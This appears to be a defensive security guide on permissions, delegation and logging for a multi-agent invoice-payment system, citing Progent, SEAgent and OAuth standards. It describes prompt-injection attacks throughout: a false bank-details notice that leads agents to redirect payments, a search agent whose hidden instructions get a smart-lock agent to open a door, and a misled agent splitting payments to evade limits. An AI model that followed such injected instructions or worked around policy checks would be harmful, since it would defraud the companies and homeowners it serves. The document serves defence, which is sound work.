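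A tool that is safe in one agent can be dangerous in another, depending on what else the agent can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out all at once. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. Willison's examples include GitHub's MCP server, which offered all three because it could read public bug reports, access private code and publish changes.

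Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised, for example by requiring human approval. Meta's version is broader than Willison's because it covers changes as well as leaks. This difference is important for the invoice system because an attacker can steal money without learning anything confidential.

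The table applies Willison's narrower test to each of the five agents.

| Agent | Reads outsiders' text | Has private data | Communicates outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Only through the mail agent | Only through other agents | No |
| Mail agent | Yes | Yes, the invoices mailbox | No |
| Records agent | Only old notes in the database | Yes | No |
| Payments agent | Only through other agents | Yes, suppliers' account numbers | Only payment orders to the bank |
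| Report agent | Only through other agents | Only through other agents | Yes, to any address |
| All five connected | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No single agent combines all three, so a team that checked the agents one at a time could approve the whole design. But the connected system has all three, which makes the leak through the report agent possible.

Under Meta's wider rule, the records agent would be questionable even on its own, because it holds private data, can change that data, and reads some notes that came from suppliers' e-mails.

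Reviewers should therefore apply the rule to every path on the system map as well as to every agent. Meta allows an agent to start a new session with an empty context, but this doesn't help if the hostile text reaches the new session through another agent's message or through a database where it was stored during an earlier task.

To make a path safe, the company has to remove one of the three properties somewhere along it. For the leak through the report agent, it could let the mail agent pass on only the four checked fields, give the report agent only monthly totals, or restrict the report agent's e-mails to a fixed list of recipients. Any one of these would be enough if it worked perfectly, but the company should use all three because they take little effort and any of them could fail.

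A system that follows the rule can still be unsafe. Meta notes that the rule does not address agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent with only two of the properties can also cause harm. For example, an agent that reads strangers' e-mails and can reply to anyone could send fraudulent messages from the company's address without seeing any private data.

### Narrowing the tool

A general tool can often do far more than the agent's task requires. A database tool that accepts any command would let the records agent find a supplier's address, but also copy every bank account or delete the table. A shell tool, which runs any command on a computer, would let the mail agent extract text from a PDF, but would also let an attacker who misled the agent run their own program.

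A purpose-built tool does one job. The records agent could have one tool that looks up a supplier by its six-digit number and another that requests a change of bank details. A misled agent could still look up the wrong supplier or request a false change, but it could not use these tools to perform any other operation. The company has to write and maintain more tools this way, which seems worthwhile for a system that handles money.

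The next step is to limit the arguments that each tool accepts. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four kinds of check on 33 variants of unauthorised calls. The variants included extra recipients in an address list, web addresses that resembled permitted ones and file names that led into a forbidden folder.

| Check | Variants it let through, out of 33 |
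|---|---|
| Is the tool on the permitted list? | 27 |
| Do simple checks on the arguments pass? | 18 |
| Do stricter checks, written to resist evasion, pass? | 6 |
| Does the call fit what this particular task permits? | 1 |

A list of permitted tools, which many companies would regard as least privilege, stopped only six variants. The researchers chose the variants, so the exact numbers would differ elsewhere, but the gap between simple and strict checks is a good reason to have someone try to evade the checks.

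Aljumaily and colleagues also tested the task-specific check with two small open Qwen2.5 models. The models attempted the attacker's call in 64 and 84 per cent of runs, and the check let it through in 1.3 and 7.7 per cent. Both models were much weaker than current ones and the attacks did not adapt, so these results are better evidence about the check than about how often a modern agent would be misled.

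### A worked example of payment limits

The invoice company sets three limits on the payments agent. It may pay only known suppliers, at most €5,000 at a time and at most €20,000 a day. If nobody notices an attack for two days, the largest possible loss from automatic payments is:

€20,000 per day × 2 days = €40,000

The limit on each payment does not change this total, but the attacker would need at least eight payments to reach it, which gives the finance department more chances to notice. The company can also calculate the daily limit from the most it could afford to lose. If that is €10,000 and the company would need two days to discover an attack, the daily limit should be €5,000.

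The €40,000 figure holds only if the software measures the day correctly. If the total resets at midnight, a misled agent could pay out €60,000 in little more than 24 hours: €20,000 just before midnight, €20,000 the next day and €20,000 just after the following midnight. The limit should instead apply to any 24-hour period. The software should also reserve each payment's amount against the limit before it contacts the bank, or two simultaneous payments could each pass the check and together exceed the limit.

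The restriction to known suppliers works only if their bank details are protected, since a misled records agent could replace those details. An attacker could also exploit the limits by sending enough false invoices to use up the day's allowance, which would delay genuine payments.

Destinations can be limited in a similar way. The report agent should be able to send email only to the finance director, the auditors and the two board members. The company should enforce this list on its mail server as well as in the harness, because a malicious tool can add a recipient after the harness has approved the call, as postmark-mcp did. The company should ask its bank to apply the payment limits too, if the bank offers that service.

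### Enforcing the limits outside the model

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. The policy engine determines whether each call is authorised.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe an engine that blocks everything its rules do not allow. This is what security engineers call default deny. Before a tool runs, the engine takes the following steps:

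1. It takes the tool's name and arguments from the agent's proposed call.
2. It finds the rules for that tool.
3. It checks the rules that forbid calls. If one matches, it blocks the call.
4. It checks the rules that allow calls. If the arguments meet all the conditions of one rule, the tool runs.
5. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

Suppose the payments agent tries to pay €4,800 to a known supplier and has already paid out €12,000 in the past 24 hours. The payment would bring the total to €16,800, so the engine allows it. The engine blocks a payment of €5,400 because no rule allows it. Progent's published rules compare arguments with fixed values and patterns, so the company would need to add a counter for the 24-hour total.

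The company also has to choose what happens after a refusal. Progent can stop the agent, ask a person or return an error message. Its default message gives the reason and suggests trying other tools or arguments. That helps when an agent has made a mistake, but a misled payments agent might respond by splitting €5,400 into two payments of €2,700. For payments, stopping the task and telling the finance department would be better.

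If the engine fails, it should block every call. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) recommends this but also warns, based on field testing, that developers may turn the protection off entirely if the rules are too narrow. The engine must also be the only route to the tool. Shi and colleagues note that when Progent runs as a separate proxy, it cannot control tools built into the agent. The simplest safeguard is for the engine to hold the bank key, so that the payments agent cannot pay without going through the engine.

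### How well policy engines work

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two benchmarks of simulated attacks. It reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB. They also connected it to a system with a coordinator and six specialist agents, where it stopped more than 95 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. That test used one policy for the whole system, so it does not show how well separate policies for each agent would work.

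In most of these tests, a language model wrote the rules from the user's request and updated them as the agent learned more. Hostile text could influence these updates, so Progent uses a solver, a program that can prove logical statements, to check whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones blocked. If they would, Progent asks for approval. Otherwise, it applies the update automatically. On AgentDojo, 6 per cent of updates needed approval.

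*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that hostile tool results might still lead Progent to relax those rules. The solver prevents the second problem only if somebody refuses the bad updates. In the main experiments, the software accepted them all to simulate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the rules instead, no AgentDojo attack succeeded.

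Letting a model write rules also carries risks even when there is no attacker. *NOMOS* (2026) tested software that turns written policies into rules and checks them for defects. With one of those checks removed, attacks got through in 14.3, 2.1 and 7.3 per cent of cases in three types of task. The invoice system does the same few jobs every day, so its developers can avoid this problem by writing fixed rules by hand.

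The effect of these rules on ordinary work varies widely. Shi and colleagues report that Progent maintains task completion, but show this only in charts. Aljumaily and colleagues cite a completion rate of 77 per cent for CaMeL, which also enforces rules at each tool call, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system. With *NOMOS*, the completion rate was 5.0 percentage points lower for travel tasks and 8.3 points lower for banking tasks, neither a statistically significant loss, but 76 points lower for tasks on the messaging service Slack. Rules are probably easier to write for payments, where the right supplier and amount are known in advance, than for open-ended conversation.

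Blocking a call can help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that a forbidden change can spoil a task even when the agent appears to have succeeded. But it also found that such rules help only when software can determine from the system's state whether an action is allowed. An engine can check whether €5,400 is over the limit, but not whether a supplier exaggerated the hours worked. Provenance labels let the engine block more calls, but an attack that stays within the rules will still get through.

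### Choosing which actions need approval

Some actions are too important to leave to fixed rules but too useful to forbid. The company can decide which of these need a person's approval based on how much harm a wrong action could do and whether anyone could undo it.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Small harm** | Allow and record. Example: correct the spelling of a contact's name | Allow within strict limits. Example: pay €300 to the account on file |
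| **Large harm** | Require approval, or delay the effect until someone has checked it. Example: replace a supplier's bank details | Require approval every time. Example: pay €30,000, or send figures to a new address |

Reviewers should judge an action by what it makes possible later, even if it looks harmless and easy to correct. For example, if the finance department confirms changes to a supplier's bank details by calling the phone number on file, an attacker could change that number first and then answer the call. The company should require approval for changes to both phone numbers and bank details, and confirm them using contact details it held before the request arrived.

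Approval works best behind a policy engine. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who initially caught 90 per cent of bad requests and became less reliable as requests accumulated. With approval but no engine, an attacker who fully controlled the model eventually got a severe action through every time. Even when the reviewer never tired, the attacker succeeded 92.6 per cent of the time, because small chances add up over repeated requests. If each bad request has a 10 per cent chance of approval, 25 requests give the attacker about a 93 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93).

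The simulation also suggests where to spend reviewers' time. Asking them to approve the most severe actions added nothing when the strictest engine had already blocked those actions. Reviewing less severe actions after the agent had read untrusted content reduced average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale, but required 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task. These results depend on assumptions about the reviewer, so they are more reliable for ranking the controls than for estimating their exact benefit.

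Limiting the number of approval requests also helps. If the engine ended a task after three requests, the attacker's chance of success in the example above would fall from 93 to 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27). The company would still need to decide how many requests its staff can review properly, which a later section discusses.

### The finished permission table

The table lists these decisions for the invoice system, and the engine blocks anything not listed. The limits apply whichever agent requests the action, but the coordinator also needs limits on the authority it can pass on.

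| Agent | Allowed automatically | Needs a person's approval | Blocked in particular | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Send tasks in a fixed format to the other four agents | Nothing | All external tools | None outside the system |
| Mail agent | Read the invoices mailbox; pass on the four checked fields | Nothing; a person handles invoices that do not fit | Sending e-mail, opening links, running programs | Read access to one mailbox |
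| Records agent | Look up a supplier or purchase order by number; correct the spelling of a contact's name, up to 20 times a day | New suppliers; changes to bank details, telephone numbers or e-mail addresses | General database commands, deletions, changes to purchase orders | Its own database account, limited to these operations |
| Payments agent | Pay a known supplier for an invoice that matches a purchase order, up to €5,000 each and €20,000 in any 24 hours | Larger payments; payments over the 24-hour limit; the first payment after a change of bank details | Any account that is not on file | Read access to account numbers; the policy engine holds the bank key |
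| Report agent | Send monthly totals to the finance director, the auditors and the two board members | Any new recipient or type of report | Suppliers' bank details, copies of e-mails | Sending rights on one mailbox, with the same recipient list on the mail server |

The €40,000 maximum applies only to payments the agent makes automatically. If a person approved a false invoice for €30,000, the loss would increase by that amount.

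### Signs of a bad design

Shared credentials can make a permission table meaningless. If the report agent and the records agent use the same database account, the database gives both the same access. A policy engine may still limit each agent differently, but anyone who steals the account's password can bypass it. Each agent should have its own credential, with only the access listed in its row of the table.

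Unused permissions are another warning sign, because developers often add access while testing an agent and forget to remove it. The reviewers can compare the table with several months of logs and ask the owner to justify any permission the agent has not used. Some may be unused for a good reason, such as one needed only for the annual audit, but the company could grant that permission for a week each year.

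The most serious sign is a limit that exists only in the agent's standing instructions. An instruction to the payments agent never to pay more than €5,000 may work in every demonstration and still fail when an invoice contains a persuasive reason for an exception. For each limit in the table, the reviewers should ask a developer to show the code or setting that enforces it. If nobody can, they should record the limit as missing.

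## Passing authority from one agent to another

The permission table limits what each agent can do itself, but an agent that lacks a permission can still ask an agent that has it to act. The receiving agent often can't tell whether anyone with the authority to request the action did so, so it treats the request as authorized. Hardy called a program misused in this way a confused deputy, and any agent with a useful permission can become one.

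### A change of bank details that nobody authorised

When the company first built the invoice system, changes of bank details did not need approval. A finance clerk using that version asks the coordinator to process the week's invoices, and one contains the false notice of new bank details from the earlier example.

| Step | What the software checks | What nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| The mail agent reports the notice to the coordinator | The message came from the mail agent | Whether the mail agent may ask for changes to supplier data |
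| The coordinator asks the records agent to update the account | The message came from the coordinator | Whether the clerk's request covered changes to supplier data |
| The records agent writes to the database | The records agent's account has write access | For whom it is making the change |

Every check passes, and the database log shows an ordinary update by the records agent. The company gave the agent write access so it could make corrections for finance staff, but it has used that access on a stranger's behalf.

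The approval rule in the permission table would stop this particular change, but the payments agent would still accept any request from the coordinator to pay a known supplier up to €5,000 for a matching invoice, regardless of who wanted the payment. To fix this underlying cause, each request must include evidence of who authorized it.

### Whose identity the agent uses

The company has three ways to identify an agent that works for the clerk.

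| Identity | What the agent can reach | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent borrows the clerk's login | Everything the clerk can reach | Only the clerk, even for the agent's actions |
| The agent has its own identity | Everything its own account allows, whoever asked | Only the agent |
| The agent has its own identity and carries the clerk's | Only what both of them may do | Both names |

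NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* says people commonly give agents their own logins. NIST objects that this removes accountability, which matters most in areas such as payments, where a company may later have to prove who ordered a transaction.

When an agent runs on its user's login, an employee who has no right to pay suppliers can't do so by asking the agent. But an attacker who misleads a clerk's agent with a hostile e-mail can use everything the clerk can access, perhaps including payroll. If the agent has only its own identity, the attacker gets no more than the agent's access, but an employee outside finance can use that access just by asking. Having the agent carry both identities limits both the attacker and the employee.

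In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker of the technology company KloudStax says that an agent serving the whole company should use only its own identity, while one that helps a single employee should also carry that employee's identity. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* similarly distinguishes agents that act for a user from agents that start on a schedule, after an event or at another agent's request.

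If the invoice system also processes invoices overnight, no clerk has requested the work, so no user's limits apply. The company then needs a standing grant of authority that a named person in finance approved beforehand. A cautious grant would let the overnight run prepare payments but not send them.

### The intersection rule

When an agent acts for someone, it should be able to do only what the user, the task and every agent in the chain all allow:

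Allowed actions = User ∩ Task ∩ Agent 1 ∩ … ∩ Agent *n*

For a limit on amounts, the intersection is simply the smallest number. Suppose the clerk may make payments up to €10,000, the current task allows up to €2,000, and the payments agent may pay up to €5,000:

min(€10,000, €2,000, €5,000) = €2,000

The policy engine would allow a payment of €1,800 and refuse one of €2,400, although the clerk and the payments agent could each make the larger payment in a different task. The result would be different if the agent inherited authority instead.

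| Where the payments agent gets its authority | Most it can pay |
|---|---|
| The intersection of all three limits | €2,000 |
| Its own permissions, ignoring the task | €5,000 |
| The clerk's permissions, passed on in full | €10,000 |

If the agent inherited the clerk's permissions, the possible loss would be five times as large. The agent could also take actions unrelated to the payment, such as adding a new supplier.

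Applied literally, the intersection rule would block every payment in the invoice system, because the coordinator is in the chain and has no permission to pay anyone. The permission table therefore needs an extra column for what each agent may pass on. The coordinator may pass on authority to pay within the clerk's task. The mail agent may pass on four fields of data but no authority, so a request to change bank details that starts with the mail agent is unauthorized. The company has to build these limits into its own software, since Zheng and Zhang found no mechanism in A2A that stops an agent from passing on more authority than it received.

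Once the coordinator rewords a request, it is easy to lose track of the mail agent's part in it. The task limit is a useful second safeguard because it works even when nobody knows which text influenced the coordinator. If the clerk asked only for payments, the limit rules out changing bank details. But the software must set the limit before any agent reads outside text. If the coordinator writes it after reading the invoices, a hostile invoice can influence the limit.

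The policy engine should also keep a running total of all payments for a task and check it against one limit. Otherwise, if the coordinator splits the work among three agents and gives each the full €2,000, every payment could pass the check while the agents spend €6,000 in total.

The rule can't prevent misuse or mistakes within the €2,000 limit, such as a supplier inflating an invoice from €1,500 to €1,900 or the coordinator confusing two known suppliers. The company needs the purchase-order check to catch those cases.

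### Tokens that carry the authority

In OAuth, an authorization server issues access tokens, which software presents when it calls a service. For the clerk's task, a token should specify the clerk, the agent, the task, the intended recipient, the permitted action and the expiry time. A token that expires after ten minutes is much less useful to a thief than one that works for a year, and the supplier database should reject a token addressed to the payments agent.

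Most tokens still work for anyone who holds them. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension to OAuth, ties a token to a private key. The harness signs each request with that key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

The coordinator shouldn't simply forward the clerk's token to the payments agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard also known as RFC 8693, lets it trade that token for a narrower one:

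1. The clerk signs in and approves the task. The authorization server gives the coordinator's harness a token with the clerk's identity, the task number and the €2,000 limit.
2. The harness returns this token to the server, along with one that identifies the coordinator, and asks for a token addressed to the payments agent.
3. The server checks both tokens, applies the intersection rule and issues a new token. This identifies the clerk as the user and the coordinator as the agent acting for the clerk.
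4. The payments agent's harness makes a similar exchange for a token addressed to the policy engine. The new token identifies the payments agent as the current actor and lists the coordinator as an earlier one.
5. The engine checks the recipient, expiry time, limit and running total before it makes the payment.

RFC 8693 defines the exchange but leaves the amount of authority the new token carries to the server's own policy. A server could therefore comply with the standard and skip the narrowing in step 3. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, presents on-behalf-of token exchange as a replacement for impersonation, but RFC 8693 also permits impersonation. If the server issues a token that identifies only the clerk, the log has the same gap as with a borrowed login.

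The standard also requires recipients to base access decisions on the token's main fields and the current actor, and to treat entries for earlier actors as information only. The policy engine therefore can't use the list of earlier agents to enforce those agents' limits. The authorization server has to apply the limits each time it issues a token.

Ordinary OAuth permissions are short labels such as "payments", which can't express a limit of €2,000 for one supplier. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows structured permissions that include the supplier and the amount.

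If the payments agent needs more authority than the task allows, it can request approval through a separate channel. *AI Identity* describes CIBA, an OpenID standard in which the agent contacts the identity provider directly, which then prompts the user on their registered device. The agent receives a token only if the user approves. A misled agent can't fake this approval, though it can still send the user a misleading request.

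### Credential proxies

A credential proxy keeps the secret where the agent cannot access it and adds it to each outgoing call. The policy engine in the invoice system already does this with the bank key. Thakker recommends combining a proxy with short-lived credentials, because the proxy reduces the chance of a leak and expiry limits the damage from one. He also warns that a short-lived token gives little protection if the agent can read the refresh token stored beside it, because the agent could use the refresh token to obtain new tokens.

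Thakker describes four ways in which proxies go wrong:

- **The proxy adds credentials to any request.** It then becomes a confused deputy itself. The bank proxy should accept only payment calls that the engine has approved, and send them only to the bank.
- **The proxy forwards the caller's token.** Every service along the route gets a chance to steal it, so the proxy should obtain a new token for each recipient.
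- **All agents share one credential behind the proxy.** The bank's log can't distinguish them, even if each agent has its own identity inside the company.
- **The secret store runs on the same machine as the agent.** An attacker who takes over the machine may get both.

Even a well-built proxy can't tell a misled agent from one that is working properly if both make a permitted request.

### Checking again and revoking access

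A valid token shows what the authorization server allowed when it issued the token. By the time the payments agent uses it, the clerk may have changed jobs, finance may have cancelled the task, or another agent may have spent the €2,000. The policy engine should check these facts again before each privileged action.

*What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a blog post from the access control company Permit.io, argues that repeated checks can keep a small incident from becoming a system-wide confused deputy failure. Permit.io sells software for such checks, but it acknowledges that when the policy service is down, a company using them must either halt important work or accept the risk. Halting is the better choice for payments.

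Revoking authority during a task depends on these repeated checks. Many services verify a token by its signature and expiry time, without contacting the server that issued it. With a ten-minute token, an agent could keep making payments for up to ten minutes after finance cancelled the task. If the engine checks the task number against a list of cancelled tasks before each payment, the agent's next payment will fail.

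Agents that start other agents make shutdown harder. Suppose the payments agent starts a helper to investigate a disputed sum. The helper has its own loop and token, so stopping the payments agent doesn't necessarily stop the helper. The software should give the helper's token the same task number as the payments agent's and record which agent started the helper. Finance can then withdraw the authority of every agent on the task at once.

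The company should withdraw the agents' authority before it stops the programs, because an agent could make another payment before it is stopped. It should then delete the task's waiting messages, which could start the work again, and ask the bank to recall any payment it has already accepted. Revoking a token does not remove instructions saved in an agent's memory or a shared file, so somebody has to inspect everything the agents could write to.

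Incident response teams are still working out how to contain a compromised agent. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 discussed why isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach several services. The workshop report lists credential revocation and containment based on an agent's permissions among the areas that need more attention, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

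### A formal definition of privilege escalation

Privilege escalation usually means gaining access that the system's rules don't allow. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define it more broadly for agents. For a user's request *q*, they take *T*<sub>q</sub> to be the smallest set of actions needed to carry it out. The actions include tool calls and messages to other agents, with all their arguments. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action *τ* outside that set:

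*τ* ∉ *T*<sub>q</sub>

This definition is stricter than the intersection rule. A €1,900 payment to the wrong supplier is within the task's €2,000 limit but outside *T*<sub>q</sub>. However, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that people usually don't know *T*<sub>q</sub> in advance, so software can't enforce the definition directly.

They derive five routes of attack from it: hostile user requests, hostile tool results, poisoned documents that an agent retrieves, instructions in messages between agents, and unauthorised tool calls by an untrusted agent. Their main multi-agent example is a smart home built on AIOS-AutoGen, in which every agent receives every message. A user installs a web browser application whose search agent has hidden standing instructions. The search agent has no access to the lock itself, but before each search it asks the smart lock agent to open the front door, and the smart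 lock agent does so.

The attack also works if the search agent is legitimate and reads the instruction on a web page. Ji and colleagues reproduced the attacks on standard AutoGen and on AIOS-MetaGPT, where agents message each other directly. They give no success rates, so these examples show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

In another example, a homeowner asks an agent protected by CaMeL to grant door access to their daughter, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker adds a different ID to the message. CaMeL carries out the correct steps with the wrong ID and gives the attacker access. An attacker could exploit the payments agent in the same way with a false account number.

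### How SEAgent follows a request

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent to block such attacks. It draws a graph of each round of work, with a node for every user, agent, tool and document database and an arrow for every flow of information. Each tool has five labels, covering what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive the operation is, and how private and trustworthy its results are. Each agent is labeled either trusted or unverified.

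Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph against its rules. Each rule specifies a path, a condition on the labels and a response: allow, deny or ask the user. The rule for confused deputies blocks any path that leads from an unverified agent, directly or through others, to a tool whose sensitivity is above "low". This stops the search agent from opening the door through the smart lock agent.

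The same rule would miss the attack on the invoice system, because the company built the mail agent itself and would presumably label it trusted. Another SEAgent rule, which blocks paths from an unverified external source to a tool that makes sensitive changes, would catch the attack, so text from the mailbox couldn't lead to a change of bank details. But this rule would also block every payment based on an e-mailed invoice, so the company would have to add a narrow exception for invoices that pass the purchase-order check.

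The supplier database is harder because SEAgent gives a whole database one fixed label. If the company labels it trusted, a false account number saved last week looks as reliable as any other, but labeling it unverified blocks every payment that uses the database. Labeling each account number separately would avoid this problem. SEAgent also allows any action that matches no rule, so it would be safer behind a policy engine that denies actions by default.

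### What the SEAgent tests found

No attacks succeeded against the SEAgent defence on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and an extended version of InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, 39.1 per cent of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and 0.8 per cent against IsolateGPT, an earlier defence. When attackers poisoned retrieved documents in InjecAgent, 50 to 80 per cent of attacks succeeded without a defence, depending on the type of harm.

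These tests used single agents. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for confused deputy attacks between agents, so the evidence on such attacks is the smart lock example, in which SEAgent blocked the attack.

It is less clear how much SEAgent interferes with ordinary work. It wrongly blocked only two tasks on API-Bank, a set of everyday tool tasks. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use, which seems unwise because strangers can edit it.

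SEAgent clears an agent's context after each round and uses a separate memory to restore what the next round needs. With that memory on, the share of correct tool calls in API-Bank fell from 73.0 to 68.3 per cent overall, and from 74.4 to 50.0 per cent for tasks with two tools. Ji and colleagues describe the overall loss as modest, but many jobs in the invoice system involve at least two tools.

In a multi-agent benchmark, SEAgent raised the success rate from 72.0 to 74.2 per cent on travel tasks and from 52.5 to 63.1 per cent on mortgage tasks. The researchers ran this test without applying labels or enforcing policies, so the gains don't show whether the security rules would interfere with cooperation between agents.

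### The state of identity standards

Most proposals extend standards that companies already use for people and ordinary software. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposed adding agents to OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, so that users could delegate authority through tokens. In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which develops OpenID Connect, published a broader paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025). It set out what existing standards can do for today's agents and listed delegated authority among the problems that still need work. The following March, in its reply to a NIST request for information about securing AI agents, the OpenID Foundation (2026) warned of a gap between what people expect of identity systems for agents and what developers have built.

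In February 2026, NIST published a separate concept paper on agent identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposed a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing standards to agents. Its questions include how to delegate authority on a user's behalf and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. The project's first phase covers agents inside an organisation and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. That phase would therefore suit the invoice system as it is today, but not one that negotiated with unknown suppliers' agents.

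*AI Identity* reports that NIST's project and industry guidance both treat the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as a blocking gap for companies. The project's concept paper is more tentative and presents how to handle delegation only as a question.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk by one of the paper's authors. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026) set out ten principles for agents. They include giving each agent its own accountable identity, keeping its access temporary and revocable, and separating what it may do from what it decides to try.

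Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports NIST's view that stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions. NIST also acknowledges that current standards and products don't meet every principle. It plans a practice guide with working examples, but a company building a system now will have to combine these measures itself.

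The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, has standardised some of those parts and is still drafting others. In its August post, NIST pointed to three efforts still in development.

| Specification | What it could do in the invoice system | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Replace the clerk's token with one for the next agent | Standard since 2020 |
| Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) | Limit a token to one supplier and €2,000 | Standard since 2023 |
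| DPoP (RFC 9449) | Make a copied token useless without its key | Standard since 2023 |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry the clerk's identity and the task through a chain of calls, and help narrow the authority at each step | IETF draft |
| Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) | Identify each agent's program across different computing platforms | IETF drafts |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Let the company's sign-in service vouch for the clerk to another application | IETF draft |

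IETF drafts can change considerably and expire after six months unless somebody updates them, so reviewers should record which draft version a product uses. If a vendor claims that its product supports secure delegation, reviewers should run a harmless task through at least two agents and inspect the last token. The token should still identify the clerk, the current agent and the task, and its limit should be no higher than the €2,000 the clerk approved.

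## Recording and monitoring what the agents do

A token that names the clerk, the task and the €2,000 limit may expire after ten minutes, so if a supplier calls two months later to ask where its money is, the company must rely on the records it kept. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a similar example, in which several agents each make part of a decision to approve a payment, the outcome is wrong, and no one can tell from the fragmented logs which agent or design choice caused it. They recommend a unified audit log of everything agents send each other.

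### What an investigator needs to know

A log entry such as "records agent updated supplier 204417" leaves out almost everything an investigator would want to know. The log should let an investigator answer five questions about each action.

| Question | What the software records |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | An identifier for that run of the agent, and the versions of its model, standing instructions and tools |
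| For whom? | The person or standing grant behind the task, and every agent that passed the work on |
| On what input? | The messages and data in the agent's context, with the source and trust label of each |
| Under which permission? | The token and its limits, the rule that allowed or refused the call, and any approval |
| What followed? | The tool's result, the old and new values of any changed data, and the later steps that used them |

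Each run of an agent needs its own identifier because the agent's name alone doesn't distinguish between copies running at the same time. For example, three copies of the payments agent may be running, one of them still using last week's instructions.

The record of an approval should include exactly what the approver saw. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes the log of an attack in which a file contained a program disguised as the only way to read the file. One agent hesitated to run the program, the coordinator asked the user to confirm, and the user agreed. The program then sent one of the user's files to an outside server. If the log had recorded only "user approved", a reviewer would blame the user without seeing how little the coordinator had explained.

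The harness should write the record of what the agents do, because a model's account of its own work may be wrong. The model's stated reason for each action is also worth logging with the action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to look for discrepancies between the two.

### Keeping one trace across several agents

A trace links all the messages, tool calls and decisions that belong to one task. The harnesses build it as follows:

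1. The harness that receives the clerk's request creates a trace identifier.
2. Every step gets an identifier of its own and records which step caused it.
3. Every message and tool call carries the trace identifier and the identifier of the step that sent it.
4. The receiving harness starts a new step and names the sending step as its cause.
5. When an agent saves data, the software stores both identifiers beside the value.

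Ordinary tracing systems already do most of this. Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines how web requests carry the identifiers. But developers mostly use traces to find slow or broken software, and often keep only a sample to save space. If the company kept only 1 per cent of its traces, it would probably have no record of the invoice that mattered. It should keep every trace for any task that can move money or change supplier data.

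The harness should also create a new trace identifier for anything that arrives from outside and note the sender's identifier separately. Otherwise an outsider could reuse an old identifier and mix their messages into the record of a genuine task.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting traces and other operating data. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to model calls, agent runs and tool calls, so that one program can read records from several vendors' products. In 2025 the project still labelled these conventions as in development, so the names could change. Reviewers should record the version each product uses and check that an update hasn't emptied a field. The conventions leave out the text of prompts and answers unless a developer turns it on. The company will probably also have to add its own fields for trust labels and the person behind the task.

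An MCP request has a metadata field that can carry the trace identifier. This field matters more now that the July version has dropped the session identifier, but it helps only if the server records the trace identifier and passes it on. A2A gives each task an identifier and can group related tasks under a second one, and web requests between A2A agents can also carry Trace Context. The trace will show what the invoice system sent to the other company's agent and what came back, but not what that agent did in between, so a contract should require the partner to record the same trace identifier in its own logs.

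### The trace of a false notice

The table shows what the record would have looked like in the first version of the invoice system, before the company introduced the structured handoff and the approval rule. A clerk asks for the week's invoices, and one of them contains the false notice about bank details. The last row comes from a different task, five weeks later.

| Task and step | Caused by | Agent run | Authority used | Input and its label | Action |
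|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-481, step 1 | Clerk | Coordinator 7 | Clerk's request to pay invoices, up to €2,000 | Clerk's request: trusted | Asks for new invoices |
| T-481, step 2 | Step 1 | Mail agent 12 | Read access to the mailbox | E-mail 5531: untrusted | Reports an invoice and a notice of new bank details |
| T-481, step 3 | Step 2 | Coordinator 7 | Right to give other agents work | Mail agent's report: untrusted | Asks for a change of account |
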